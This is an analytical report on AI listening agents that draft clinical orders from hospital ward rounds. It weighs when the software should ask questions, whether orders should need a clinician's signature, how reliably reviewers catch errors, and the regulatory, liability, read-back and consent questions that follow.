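Doubt about which patient the team is discussing is an exception, because everything said afterwards could go into the wrong chart. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such basic information loses its value by giving AI agents incomplete instructions for computer tasks and supplying the missing piece at different points. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the true goal after 10% of the work succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time. The rate was 50% when they learned it after 30% of the work and 39% after 70%, about the same as when they never learned it.

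Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, until about halfway through the work. When it came after 90% of the work, the agents did worse (25%) than with no help (33%). By then they had been acting on wrong assumptions. A listening agent that drafts nothing until the team has finished with the patient has less to undo, so it can wait to ask most questions.

The developers should decide when the system asks a question, because models ask at very different rates without such rules. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked for help in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models may behave differently, but a hospital shouldn't have to discover how while treating patients.

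The best time to ask is probably just before the team leaves each patient, while the people who know the answers are still there. Some teams already stop to check at this point. In the intensive care unit described in *Clinician-Driven Design of VitalPAD*, a doctor wrote down the orders and the team completed a checklist before going to the next patient. Prompts from a person may help at this stage. *Empiric antibiotic, mechanical ventilation, and central venous catheter duration as potential factors* (Weiss, Persell and colleagues, 2012) describes a unit where someone prompted doctors face to face about overlooked items on a rounding checklist. The prompted group used fewer antibiotics started before a confirmed diagnosis and less mechanical ventilation. It also had lower risk-adjusted mortality, though one unit is weak evidence for that. Doctors may be more likely to ignore a prompt on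 a screen than one from a colleague.

Questions about details can wait until after the round, when the resident is at a computer and can answer several together, but by then the cardiologist has left and the resident is relying on memory. *A systems analysis of ward rounds in plastic surgery* found that the senior trainee on the round didn't systematically check whether the most junior doctor had noted every job, and suggested that another trainee check the list at the end. That check would be a good time to go through the software's unanswered questions.

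Whom the system should ask depends on what is unclear. Only the attending physician, or someone else entitled to decide, can say whether a plan is settled. The resident can usually fill in details, and the pharmacist should answer the dose query. On the invented round, the resident who will sign the orders also suggested restarting apixaban, so the system should not rely on the resident alone to say whether the team agreed to it.

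The nurse may know best when the blood test is due, but the software shouldn't ask while the nurse is giving out drugs. Nurses are hard to shield from interruptions at that time. In the randomised trial *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, nurses were interrupted at 15% of observed opportunities for error when they wore the vests and 21% when they didn't. This difference could be due to chance.

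Some questions will get no answer, so each needs a safe default. For the haemoglobin, the software can leave a draft order with the time blank and remind the resident well before six this evening. For apixaban, it should draft nothing and show the restart as undecided.

### Should any order go through without a signature?

The argument for automatic execution, in which the software places an order without waiting for a signature, is that a draft doesn't help the patient until someone signs it. In *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?*, critical care teams tended to put off complicated orders until after morning rounds, and then had to choose between entering them and seeing another patient. On the plastic surgery ward, the doctors could forget a job if nobody wrote it on the patient list. If the resident is called to an emergency, the order for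 the invented patient's blood test could still be unsigned after six o'clock, even if the draft is perfect.

Staff also act on spoken orders already. *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection System* describes a case in which a staff member changed a patient's drug rate 76 minutes before anyone updated the order. A chart check confirmed that the change was correct and followed a spoken order at the bedside. Until the update, the record showed an out-of-date instruction. Software that entered the order immediately would have made the record safer for the next person who read it.

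The argument for drafting is that a clinician can stop a false order by not signing it, which matters most where a mistake can't be undone. The same model can compare the two. Suppose a needless blood test counts as a loss of 10 once it is done, and a mistaken dose of apixaban as a loss of 1,000. Clinicians sign about one in ten false drafts, which gives roughly the values of F used earlier (2 and 100). They also fail to sign one in ten correct drafts in time. If the software is right 95% of the time, the expected losses are as follows.

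| Order | Automatic | Draft | Automatic is better when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat haemoglobin | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Restart apixaban | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.95 | 0.999 |

With these numbers, automatic execution is four times better than drafting for the blood test and more than eight times worse for the blood thinner, apixaban. For apixaban at this probability, asking, with a loss of 1, would be better than either. The result for the blood test depends heavily on how many drafts go unsigned. If reminders cut the unsigned share from one in ten to one in a hundred, drafting would have a loss of 0.29 and be the better choice for the blood test too. A hospital should try reminders first, because they leave its doctors' authority intact.

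The threshold for apixaban is also practically impossible to verify. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 900 such orders is false, a hospital would have to check about 2,700 in a row without finding a mistake. For blood tests, checking a few dozen orders would show whether the software is right more than 80% of the time.

If a hospital wants to try automatic execution, tests that are hours away are the sensible place to start. The software could place the haemoglobin order at the end of the discussion, tell the resident and the nurse, and let either of them cancel it before anyone takes blood. Orders to stop a drug shouldn't be included, although they may look equally harmless because they give the patient nothing. In the earlier example of the patient with a three-week-old stent, automatic execution would have stopped both antiplatelet drugs on the surgeon's word while the cardiologist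 was still objecting.

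## Will a clinician's review catch a wrong order?

The comparison between drafting and automatic execution used an invented figure, that clinicians sign only one in ten false drafts. The case for requiring a signature depends on that figure. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate on ward rounds, and a simulation with messages to patients suggests that it could be several times higher.

### What the reviewer has to notice

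Suppose the software misinterprets the invented round and drafts an order to restart apixaban today. The draft itself looks normal, so the resident has to remember that the attending physician said to wait for the endoscopy to catch the error.

Other mistakes are much easier to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of Epic's scribe in a cardiology clinic, describes a draft in which pantoprazole, a stomach drug, became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Another draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer. The cardiologists noticed because they don't give that kind of advice, but the same line would look normal on a round with a cancer specialist.

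The resident may also have missed part of the discussion while answering a page or entering the previous patient's orders. Sometimes a colleague who wasn't on the round signs the orders. In a clinic, the person checking the draft has just had the conversation. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, describe clinicians in an English pilot who switched off the scribe at the end of each consultation and reviewed its output then. On a ward round, a resident may get to the drafts two hours later, after seeing eight more patients.

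Reading the draft first may also affect what the resident remembers. Participants in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* worried about anchoring, in which a clinician's reasoning shifts towards the AI summary. The effect would be especially strong on the invented round, because the resident suggested restarting apixaban and would be reading a draft that matches that suggestion.

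The number of drafts also matters. The Norwegian recordings contained about five decisions per encounter of the types that can lead to an order, so a round of nine patients might produce up to 45 drafts. If one of them is false, the resident has to spot it while approving the other 44.

A missed order is harder to catch, because there is nothing on the screen to question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes both problems in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead them to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. A resident who writes the job list by hand knows that anything left off will be forgotten. The same resident may not check a tidy list of drafts for the haemoglobin test, because the list already looks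 complete.

### How often do people miss errors in AI drafts?

The most relevant experiment studied patient messages rather than orders. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

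This applies only loosely to rounds. The patients were fictional, so the doctors had no memory of them to check the draft against, whereas a resident has usually heard at least some of the discussion. But a colleague's rejected proposal could be more convincing than an error that researchers planted.

If residents signed 40% of false apixaban drafts instead of 10%, the expected loss from a false draft in the earlier model would rise from 100 to 400. The software should then draft an order only when it is more than 99.75% sure, up from 99%, and otherwise ask. Requiring a signature would still be better than placing orders automatically. With software that is right 95% of the time, the expected loss would be about 21 for drafting and 50 for automatic placement. So an unreliable check is worth keeping, but a hospital shouldn't use it as a reason to accept less accurate software.

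*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. These edits are some reassurance, but they don't show that anybody checked the facts, since a doctor may soften the tone of a reply and leave a wrong date in it. Orders also offer less to edit. A draft order for apixaban has a drug, a dose and a start time, and if all three look fine, the clinician will probably sign it.

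Studies of scribe notes mostly count the errors that clinicians noticed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes, and physicians rated 356 of them for accidental inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. A rejected proposal written up as the plan would probably count as an accidental inclusion, but the physicians could only report it if they recognised it as accidental. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* has the same limitation. Clinicians in that study considered the scribe safe as long as somebody examined every note, and the evidence for its safety came from clinicians auditing their own notes.

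These reports do show that reviewers catch some errors that would matter for orders. In the outpatient trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including medications and investigations that nobody had discussed. A fifth of those staff said it happened frequently. The survey can't show how much invented content they missed.

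The share of drafts that clinicians sign unchanged would be a better clue. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. If a ward's drafts have errors about that often and its doctors sign half of them unchanged, the doctors must be signing some errors, although many will be trivial.

### What wrong-patient orders teach

Hospitals have much better data on an older mistake, entering an order in the wrong patient's chart. Staff rarely report it, so Adelman and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched the record system for signs of it. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts cases in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes. The researchers telephoned the clinicians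 soon afterwards and confirmed that about three-quarters of these cases were wrong-patient orders.

They then randomly assigned clinicians to different checks. One group had to click to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, and retract-and-reorder events fell by about 16%. Another group had to type in identifying details about the patient, and events fell by about 40%. Typing probably worked better because it makes people bring the patient to mind, whereas they can click "yes" without thinking.

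For a listening agent, this suggests that a "Sign" button on its own is a weak check. But the identity check would only partly solve the potassium mix-up in the earlier example, where two doctors were still discussing the previous patient after the recording had moved on to the next. The software will detect a mismatch if the resident types the details of the woman they have in mind. But if they copy the details from the open chart, everything will match, and the potassium will go to the woman with failing kidneys.

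Wrong-patient orders are also rare, which makes them hard to watch for. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* cites estimates that clinicians in the United States place more than 99.9% of orders for the correct patient, but still place about 600,000 a year for the wrong one. The study covered 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event when patients in a children's hospital system had photographs. Both studies compared patients with and without photographs, who may have differed in other ways. Still, a photograph takes none of the doctor's time, so it is worth showing one beside each draft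 order.

Retract-and-reorder misses every error that the clinician doesn't notice within minutes. It would also miss a false apixaban order, because a resident who caught it would cancel it without reordering the drug for another patient. To detect false orders like this, a hospital would need to count something else, such as drafts that a clinician signs and then cancels within the hour. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 papers and found a second common tool, the Void Alert Tool. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, set out a general approach to building such measures, which a hospital could adapt to AI drafts.

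### Would a warning help?

The record system could warn the resident that a patient with a recent bleed is about to get a blood thinner, but clinicians see so many warnings that they dismiss a large share. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged only about half of those overrides appropriate.

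Those alerts were about orders the clinicians had chosen themselves, so the clinicians often had a reason to continue. A resident looking at a false draft has no such reason, which might make the warning more effective. But the same warning would also appear when the team restarts the drug on purpose, and a doctor who clicks past it then will be quicker to do so next time. A warning that said "the attending physician decided against this at 9:42" would be much more useful, but the software could only give it if it had detected the refusal, in which case it shouldn't have drafted the order.

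### Aids to review

Most ways of helping the reviewer have the same limitation. If the software produces both the draft and its explanation, one misreading can make both wrong.

A provenance link exposes orders the AI made up, but it can make a rejected proposal look confirmed if it opens only the cardiologist's remark. The link would be safer if it opened everything said from the first mention of the subject to the last. On the invented round, that is only six remarks, including "Not before the scope."

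Audio playback protects against errors in the transcript. The resident can hear a "Not" that the speech recognition dropped, and will recognize the attending physician's voice even if the transcript mislabels the speaker. But playing 20 seconds of audio for each of 45 drafts takes 15 minutes, so playback makes sense only for the few orders that could do serious harm. The hospital would also have to keep the recordings long enough for the review, which raises questions of consent (discussed in the next section).

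The software can give the resident the most relevant information in the fewest words by showing who proposed a treatment and who opposed it, such as "For: resident, cardiology. Against: attending physician." But if it attributed the attending's refusal to the nurse, the resident would see a disagreement between a cardiologist and a nurse, and might well side with cardiology. When the software isn't sure who spoke, it should leave the name out.

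Separating settled orders from conditional ones would stop the resident from signing tomorrow's apixaban along with today's blood test. A conditional item shouldn't have a "Sign" button until someone has confirmed the condition. The screen could also list the proposals that the team turned down, so the resident could notice if a real decision had ended up there by mistake. This would make the screen longer, but the FDA recommends showing the most decision-relevant information first and keeping the rest available, which seems sensible here too. It also recommends telling the clinician about missing or unexpected input. For example, the software could report that it couldn't make out 12 seconds of the discussion, so the resident would know where to look for errors.

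For the most dangerous drugs, a hospital could borrow the idea behind typed identity checks. Before showing the apixaban draft, the software would ask the resident to choose "hold", "restart" or "not sure", and would then flag any disagreement between the answer and the draft. The resident would have to recall the plan before the draft could influence them. Residents might tolerate this for two or three drafts, though not for 45.

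Catching missed orders requires a check that doesn't depend on the software. The simplest is for a resident to write a short list of jobs during the round and compare it with the software's drafts afterwards. This uses some of the time the software was meant to save, but two lists made independently are unlikely to omit the same order.

### Who may sign the order?

American hospitals must meet federal conditions to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Section 482.24 of title 42 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the practitioner who gave an order, or another who is responsible for the patient's care, to date, time and authenticate it promptly, even if it was spoken. The other practitioner must also be acting within state law, hospital policies and the medical staff's own rules, according to the text of the rule quoted in Noridian Medicare's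 *Order Authentication Requirements* (2018). In 2012, regulators made permanent the option for another practitioner to authenticate orders, dropped a 48-hour deadline for authenticating spoken orders and left the timing to state law, according to the Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012).

So a resident with the right to sign can authenticate the false apixaban order as easily as a correct one. The rule ensures that an identifiable, authorised person approved the order, but not that the team chose it.

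Automatic execution fits the rule less well, because the attending physician who said "Repeat the haemoglobin at six" on the round was talking to the team. A hospital might argue that this was a spoken order, that the software only wrote it down, and that a doctor can authenticate it later. But a nurse who takes a spoken order knows that the doctor is giving one, and can ask which six o'clock the doctor meant.

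States have started to add their own rules. Rhode Island requires a review of the scribe's note, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. That review can help catch a false plan in the note, but not an order that the software never drafted.

NHS England, which oversees England's health service, tells health organisations in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* to make sure that users review and approve any output before anyone acts on it. It also warns that an AI scribe may mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. The error on a ward round is similar, but the hypothetical comes from a doctor. NHS England advises organisations to monitor accuracy with data that they collect and analyse independently of the manufacturer.

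A joint letter from NHS England and the British device regulator in July 2026 increased the reliance on review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) states that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the software's output before anyone relies on it for care. The letter also says that scribes are expected to start ordering medicines and tests, and it tells hospital boards to consider automation bias. National support will start in outpatient clinics, so wards may get the more advanced functions before they get much help using them.

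### When does drafting orders make software a medical device?

Makers of medical devices have to meet safety requirements that don't apply to ordinary office software. In Britain, whether a product is a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives nine examples. The table applies the closest ones to a ward round, alongside the less settled American position.

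| What the software does | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises the discussion | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Turns what the team said into a draft for a clinician to confirm | Not a device, if it adds no new recommendation | Unclear, but possibly administrative support |
| Suggests a treatment of its own | A device | Can be a device, unless it meets the FDA's four criteria |
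| Works out which tests are needed and orders them without review | A device | No specific rule yet for generative AI |

A product that places orders without review, but only those the attending physician explicitly asked for, falls between the British examples. The automatic agent in the MHRA's example decides which tests the patient needs. The automatic haemoglobin test discussed earlier would not require that judgement, at least when the software works as intended.

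Software that drafts an order for apixaban after the team has rejected the drug is in effect recommending it, even though the software's maker meant it only to record decisions. The MHRA states that unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, so a product could make this mistake regularly and still not count as a medical device. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to reduce known risks through design before they resort to warnings.

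Doctors' organisations have objected to relying on intended purpose. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them, and that responsibility will fall on clinicians and hospitals. The MHRA's own examples include two scribes with identical functions, but only one counts as a device because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also complain that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. This objection seems stronger for draft orders than for draft letters. If doctors overlook errors as often as they did in the messaging experiment, regulators need evidence that doctors' checks work to justify exempting software on that basis.

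Counting as a medical device doesn't guarantee an outside inspection either. In Great Britain, only products in class IIa or above need certification from an approved body, and software that doesn't support diagnosis may fall into class I.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that in the United States, the FDA probably wouldn't regulate software that only transcribes notes, but could regulate the same software's treatment suggestions. Decision-support software is exempt from the device rules if it meets four criteria: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals from the body, it works with ordinary medical information, it supports the clinician's judgement without directing it, and it lets the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation. The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the last criterion, because the clinician probably won't have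 time to do this review. A resident with 45 drafts may also lack the time, even for a decision that isn't urgent, such as restarting apixaban.

It is less clear whether a draft taken from conversation counts as decision support. The FDA has signalled that it considers some functions that help with clinical documentation administrative, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's view of the wider range of functions is still uncertain.

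In August, the FDA (2026) opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI, including questions about agents that take actions. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists starting a set of clinical orders as an example of fully autonomous action. On this scale, an unsigned draft order for a blood test would rank near the bottom and an automatic order for a blood thinner near the top, much as in the earlier model.

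The paper isn't guidance, and it leaves open which functions are devices (Covington, 2026). The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

### Who answers for the order?

Suppose the resident signs the mistaken draft order for apixaban, a nurse gives the tablet, and the patient bleeds again. The cardiologist voiced the order and the software drafted it, but the attending physician had decided against it.

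The resident is the most exposed to blame, because signing the draft turned it into an order. "The software wrote it" is a poor defence when the hospital's rules require the signer to check. The cardiologist had no reason to expect that advice a colleague had declined would become an order. The attending physician made the right decision but is still responsible for the patient and usually for supervising the resident. The pharmacist and the nurse may have to explain why they didn't question the drug.

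The hospital chose the software and decided how many drafts one resident should check. NHS England warns that an NHS trust, the organisation that runs the hospital, may have to meet a claim under its non-delegable duty of care, a duty it can't pass on to a contractor. This can happen if nobody can establish which party was liable, or if the supplier lacks enough insurance. The trust could still take action against the supplier, so it matters what their contract says about errors.

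NHS England calls liability for these products "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. Courts would have to decide how carefully a reasonable doctor checks a draft that comes with a colleague's actual words. They might also have to decide whether a supplier is at fault when its product attributes a remark to the wrong person, even though the supplier had warned users that this could happen. A log showing that the resident spent two seconds on the draft could count against the resident, or against the hospital if it hadn't allowed enough time for the check.

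Such arguments will be easier to settle if the hospital keeps the relevant part of the transcript, the original draft, any changes and the name of whoever signed. Even then, if the draft omits an order to repeat the haemoglobin at six and nobody does the test, the only record of the order may be the attending physician's words in a transcript, if the hospital kept one. There may be nothing to show whose job it was to notice the omission.

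## Can a team make its decisions easier to recognise without stifling discussion?

If the software leaves out the repeat haemoglobin on the invented round, nobody may notice until the evening. If the team read the orders aloud before leaving the bed, the attending physician or the nurse could catch the omission in time. Hospitals used checks like this long before AI scribes existed, and a team can adopt them without changing its software. Small studies suggest that these checks reduce errors, but how they would affect discussion with a recorder running is still mostly guesswork.

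### Reading the orders back

In a read-back, the listener repeats an instruction and the speaker confirms or corrects it, as pilots do with air traffic control. Cincinnati Children's Hospital introduced read-backs on ward rounds, where residents entered orders on a laptop while the team talked. Michael Vossmeyer, who led the work, argues that when someone on a round says "Let's change this medicine to ceftriaxone" and gives a dose, "that's really a verbal order" (*To prevent ordering errors, one hospital is bringing read-backs to the bedside*, Today's Hospitalist).

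According to HealthDay's *Reading Back Verbal Orders Cuts Medical Mistakes*, the error rate fell from 9.1% of cases to zero once residents read each order back as they entered it. Two of the earlier errors were wrong drugs, but most would have done no harm.

This was a small before-and-after comparison presented at a conference. HealthDay reports fewer than seven original errors in 70 cases, but no whole number of errors out of 70 gives 9.1%, so the true count is unclear. If the second check also covered about 70 cases, the true error rate could still be about 4% even though the check found no errors.

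In Cincinnati, the attending physician or chief resident gave the orders, so the study tested whether residents entered them correctly. It didn't test whether a read-back stops a rejected proposal from becoming an order. A read-back probably would do so on the invented round, because the attending physician would immediately say "no" to "apixaban 5 mg twice daily, starting today", provided they were still at the bedside and listening.

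Repeating an order also gives the microphone a second chance to pick it up. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, a study of trauma teams, 127 of 163 spoken drug orders (78%) were audible. If the order and the reply repeating it each had an independent 78% chance of being audible, at least one would be audible 95% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a noise that drowns out the order may drown out the reply too.

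A unit manual from Washington University in St. Louis has the team open the orders on a computer after each patient and read them aloud with the patient's nurse, while a senior trainee listens for anything missed or misinterpreted. This suits a listening agent better than repeating the plan from memory, because a resident could recite the plan perfectly and still miss a mistaken draft order for apixaban on the screen.

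A team can also place its orders accurately and still have a poor plan. *Use of a Novel, Electronic Health Record-Centered, Interprofessional ICU Rounding Simulation* (Bordley, Sakata and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated intensive care rounds with 28 teams of residents, nurses and pharmacists. The teams requested an average of 21.8 orders per case and placed 21.6, although an extra order could offset a missed one in these averages. Only half the teams listed the main diagnosis as a possibility.

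Verma and colleagues took the recordings for their scribe study from simulations developed in the same laboratory. The transcripts ended with the team listing the day's new and discontinued orders, and the final prompt asked the model for matching lists. They suggest that clinicians could use a closing list like this to bring their rounds closer to the note template, if it doesn't add to their work. They didn't run the models on the same transcripts without the list, so the study doesn't show how much of the 80% accuracy depended on it.

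### Larger studies of structured talk

Larger studies have tested changes to several habits at once. I-PASS is a fixed structure for handing patients over to another doctor, and it ends with a summary by the doctor taking over. *Handoff Communication between Remote Healthcare Facilities* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% after hospitals introduced I-PASS.

The review *Experience of care of hospitalized newborns and young children and their parents* describes a 2018 study by Khan and colleagues of real rounds. Doctors, nurses and families at seven North American hospitals designed a standard structure for children's rounds that encouraged families to take part. After the hospitals introduced it, harmful errors fell by 38%, but the total number of errors didn't change. Rounds took no longer, and teaching didn't suffer.

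The last result is the best evidence that a team can add structure without stifling discussion, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of a programme that did not involve AI scribes. The comparison also cannot show how much a spoken summary contributed. *Patient and Family-Centered I-PASS SCORE Program*, a set of training materials for rounds of this kind, also covers plain language, written information and teach-back, in which the listener explains the plan in their own words.

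### Goals sheets, fixed phrases and pauses

A daily goals sheet is a short form on which the team writes what should happen to the patient that day. The case for using one is more indirect. *Implementing Rounding Checklists in a Pediatric Oncologic Intensive Care Unit* lists unclear goals among the possible causes of miscommunication on rounds. A sheet with a line for sedation would also give staff a place to write the spoken goals that Collins and colleagues often found missing from the record.

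But having a form doesn't ensure that anyone fills it in, and the improvements Weiss and colleagues reported came when someone was prompting the doctors. If the team does complete the form, it can also serve as the independent job list for checking the software's drafts.

A team could apply Microsoft's advice to voice a clear intent more strictly, by agreeing that the software drafts an order only after somebody says a fixed phrase such as "for the orders". The cardiologist would have no reason to say this while giving advice, so false orders should become rarer. But the software would miss an order whenever somebody forgot the phrase. If a round produces 45 decisions that need orders and the team forgets the phrase for one in ten, the software misses four or five. It seems easier to say the phrase once per patient, at the start of the summary.

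Pausing the recording for teaching would keep "you'd give iron for this" away from the software, but people don't always know in advance whether a conversation will stay teaching or lead to a decision. A question to a student can expose a gap in the plan, and the attending physician may change the treatment while the recorder is off. On the invented round, suppose the resident pauses the recording when the disagreement starts and resumes it in time for "Hold today. Repeat the haemoglobin at six." The recording then contains a clear instruction to hold something, but not the name of the drug. A team that pauses the recording therefore needs to give a full summary after resuming it.

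### A better ending for the apixaban discussion

After the attending physician's last remark, the resident could say:

"For the orders, Mr Reed in bed four gets no apixaban today, and the old order is already stopped. The one new order is a haemoglobin at six this evening. We restart apixaban tomorrow only if he's had the scope, the endoscopist says it's safe, and the morning haemoglobin is no more than ten below today's. Otherwise it stays off and I ring you. Pharmacy confirms the dose before anyone orders it. Cardiology advised restarting today because of the stroke risk. Have I missed anything?"

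The attending physician answers, "No, that's the plan," and the nurse adds, "No apixaban, bloods at six tonight."

Before giving this summary, the resident has to settle what the original conversation left open. The attending physician has to say which six o'clock is meant, how large a fall in haemoglobin is acceptable (ten grams per litre in this invented case) and what happens if the endoscopy is delayed. The patient's name and bed help prevent an entry in the wrong chart. The summary presents the cardiologist's advice as advice, giving the reason but omitting the dose that made it look like an order.

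A recap works better when the resident states the plan and the attending physician confirms it than when the attending physician does both. The resident will enter the orders, so hearing the resident's version lets the team correct any misunderstanding in time. The software also gets a complete statement of the plan, followed by agreement from the person entitled to decide. The attending physician has to confirm aloud instead of nodding. A closing question gives the pharmacist a chance to object, although a junior colleague may still find it hard to do so.

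This summary has about 85 words and takes roughly half a minute to say. Nine like it would add about five minutes to a 105-minute round. In intensive care units that spend 4.3 minutes on each patient, half a minute is more than a tenth of the time. But many patients have simpler plans that need shorter summaries, and the summaries save some time later because nurses don't have to phone the resident to ask which six o'clock the team meant.

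### What clinicians expect recording to do to their talk

Jalilian and colleagues interviewed 52 intensive care clinicians at UCLA, a university health system in Los Angeles, between April and July 2025 for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*. The group consisted of 18 attending physicians, 10 trainees, 9 nurses, 10 respiratory therapists and 5 advanced practice practitioners (such as nurse practitioners). UCLA's clinics already used a scribe made by Nabla, but its inpatient units didn't. The participants watched a demonstration and then described what they thought would happen.

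Many expected a scribe to change how the team talked, mostly for the better. One attending physician predicted fewer "off-the-cuff ridiculous remarks" and more precise terms, such as "prerenal acute kidney injury" instead of "AKI". Another expected teams to adapt their speech so that the scribe could work properly. Some thought that explaining their reasoning aloud would also make rounds more useful for teaching.

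Others expected people to hold back. A respiratory therapist thought a scribe could make people less frank when describing a case, and a trainee compared it to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Part of the worry came from not knowing what the hospital would keep, and one respiratory therapist asked whether it would be the audio, a transcript or only a summary.

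In the published quotations, the people who predict clearer speech are mainly attending physicians, and those who fear being watched are mainly trainees, nurses and respiratory therapists. Jalilian and colleagues warn against reading their results as differences between roles, because some groups were small. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an attending physician who thinks aloud on a recording risks little, while a resident whose wrong suggestion goes into a transcript may worry that an assessor will read it.

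For *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten first-year doctors at an Irish hospital who had taken part in simulated orthopaedic rounds with Heidi, an AI scribe. Each had led at least one round and operated the scribe at least once. The doctors found that the notes needed checking (one recorded an Aquacel dressing as an "axial dressing"), but were impressed by how well the scribe filtered out background noise.

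The doctors realised that teams leave a lot unsaid on their usual rounds. With the scribe, somebody would have to say the patient's early warning score, which summarises how unwell the patient is, or mention that the patient is on antibiotics. One doctor thought saying such things aloud would probably improve the round. A doctor with a hearing impairment described the scribe as "another set of ears", so a written record may let some people take a fuller part. Several expected resistance from senior colleagues, who would have to change their habits even though the juniors write the notes.

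These doctors had used the software, but they were still only predicting how real rounds would change. First-year doctors also led the simulations, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a resident has to contradict an attending physician while being recorded.

No published study seems to have compared a ward team's talk with the recorder on and off. The nearest observation comes from one-to-one consultations in primary care, where a clinician who used a scribe had learned to ask patients who said "here" where they meant. The clinician reported this change towards clearer speech, but nobody measured it. It also gives no evidence about dissent, because no colleague was in the room. Studies that film hospital encounters are no substitute for a direct comparison, because staff may speak freely for researchers who promise confidentiality but less freely when their employer keeps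 the recording.

### Who has to agree to the recording?

Most consent rules for scribes are written for a patient and a clinician in a private room. In *A Survey of Rounding Practices in Canadian Adult Intensive Care Units*, 82% of the units that responded held rounds at the bedside, where relatives and other patients may overhear. The rounds described in *Clinician-Driven Design of VitalPAD* typically had five to ten participants, but more than twenty for patients who had undergone heart surgery, and sometimes included researchers or ethicists. Verma and colleagues ask whether everyone in an open intensive care unit would have to consent, and what to do about people who arrive after the round starts.

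The American disclosure laws of 2026 don't address this question. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) requires health professionals to tell the patient aloud before they record any part of an appointment or treatment for AI to transcribe. The licensing board may discipline those who don't. The law took effect on 1 August, according to the legislature's *HB475* page (2026). That page still has a heading about obtaining consent. The original *House Bill No. 475* (2026) required verbal consent and an option to opt out, but the enacted text requires neither.

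Rhode Island's law has a similar gap. As introduced, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026) required providers only to notify patients when AI documents a visit. The final version, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026), also requires providers to check the documentation afterwards. One sponsor says in the assembly's announcement, *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), that patients will be able to opt out, but the quoted section doesn't give them that right. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that a separate Rhode Island law requires written consent when AI is used in recorded therapy sessions.

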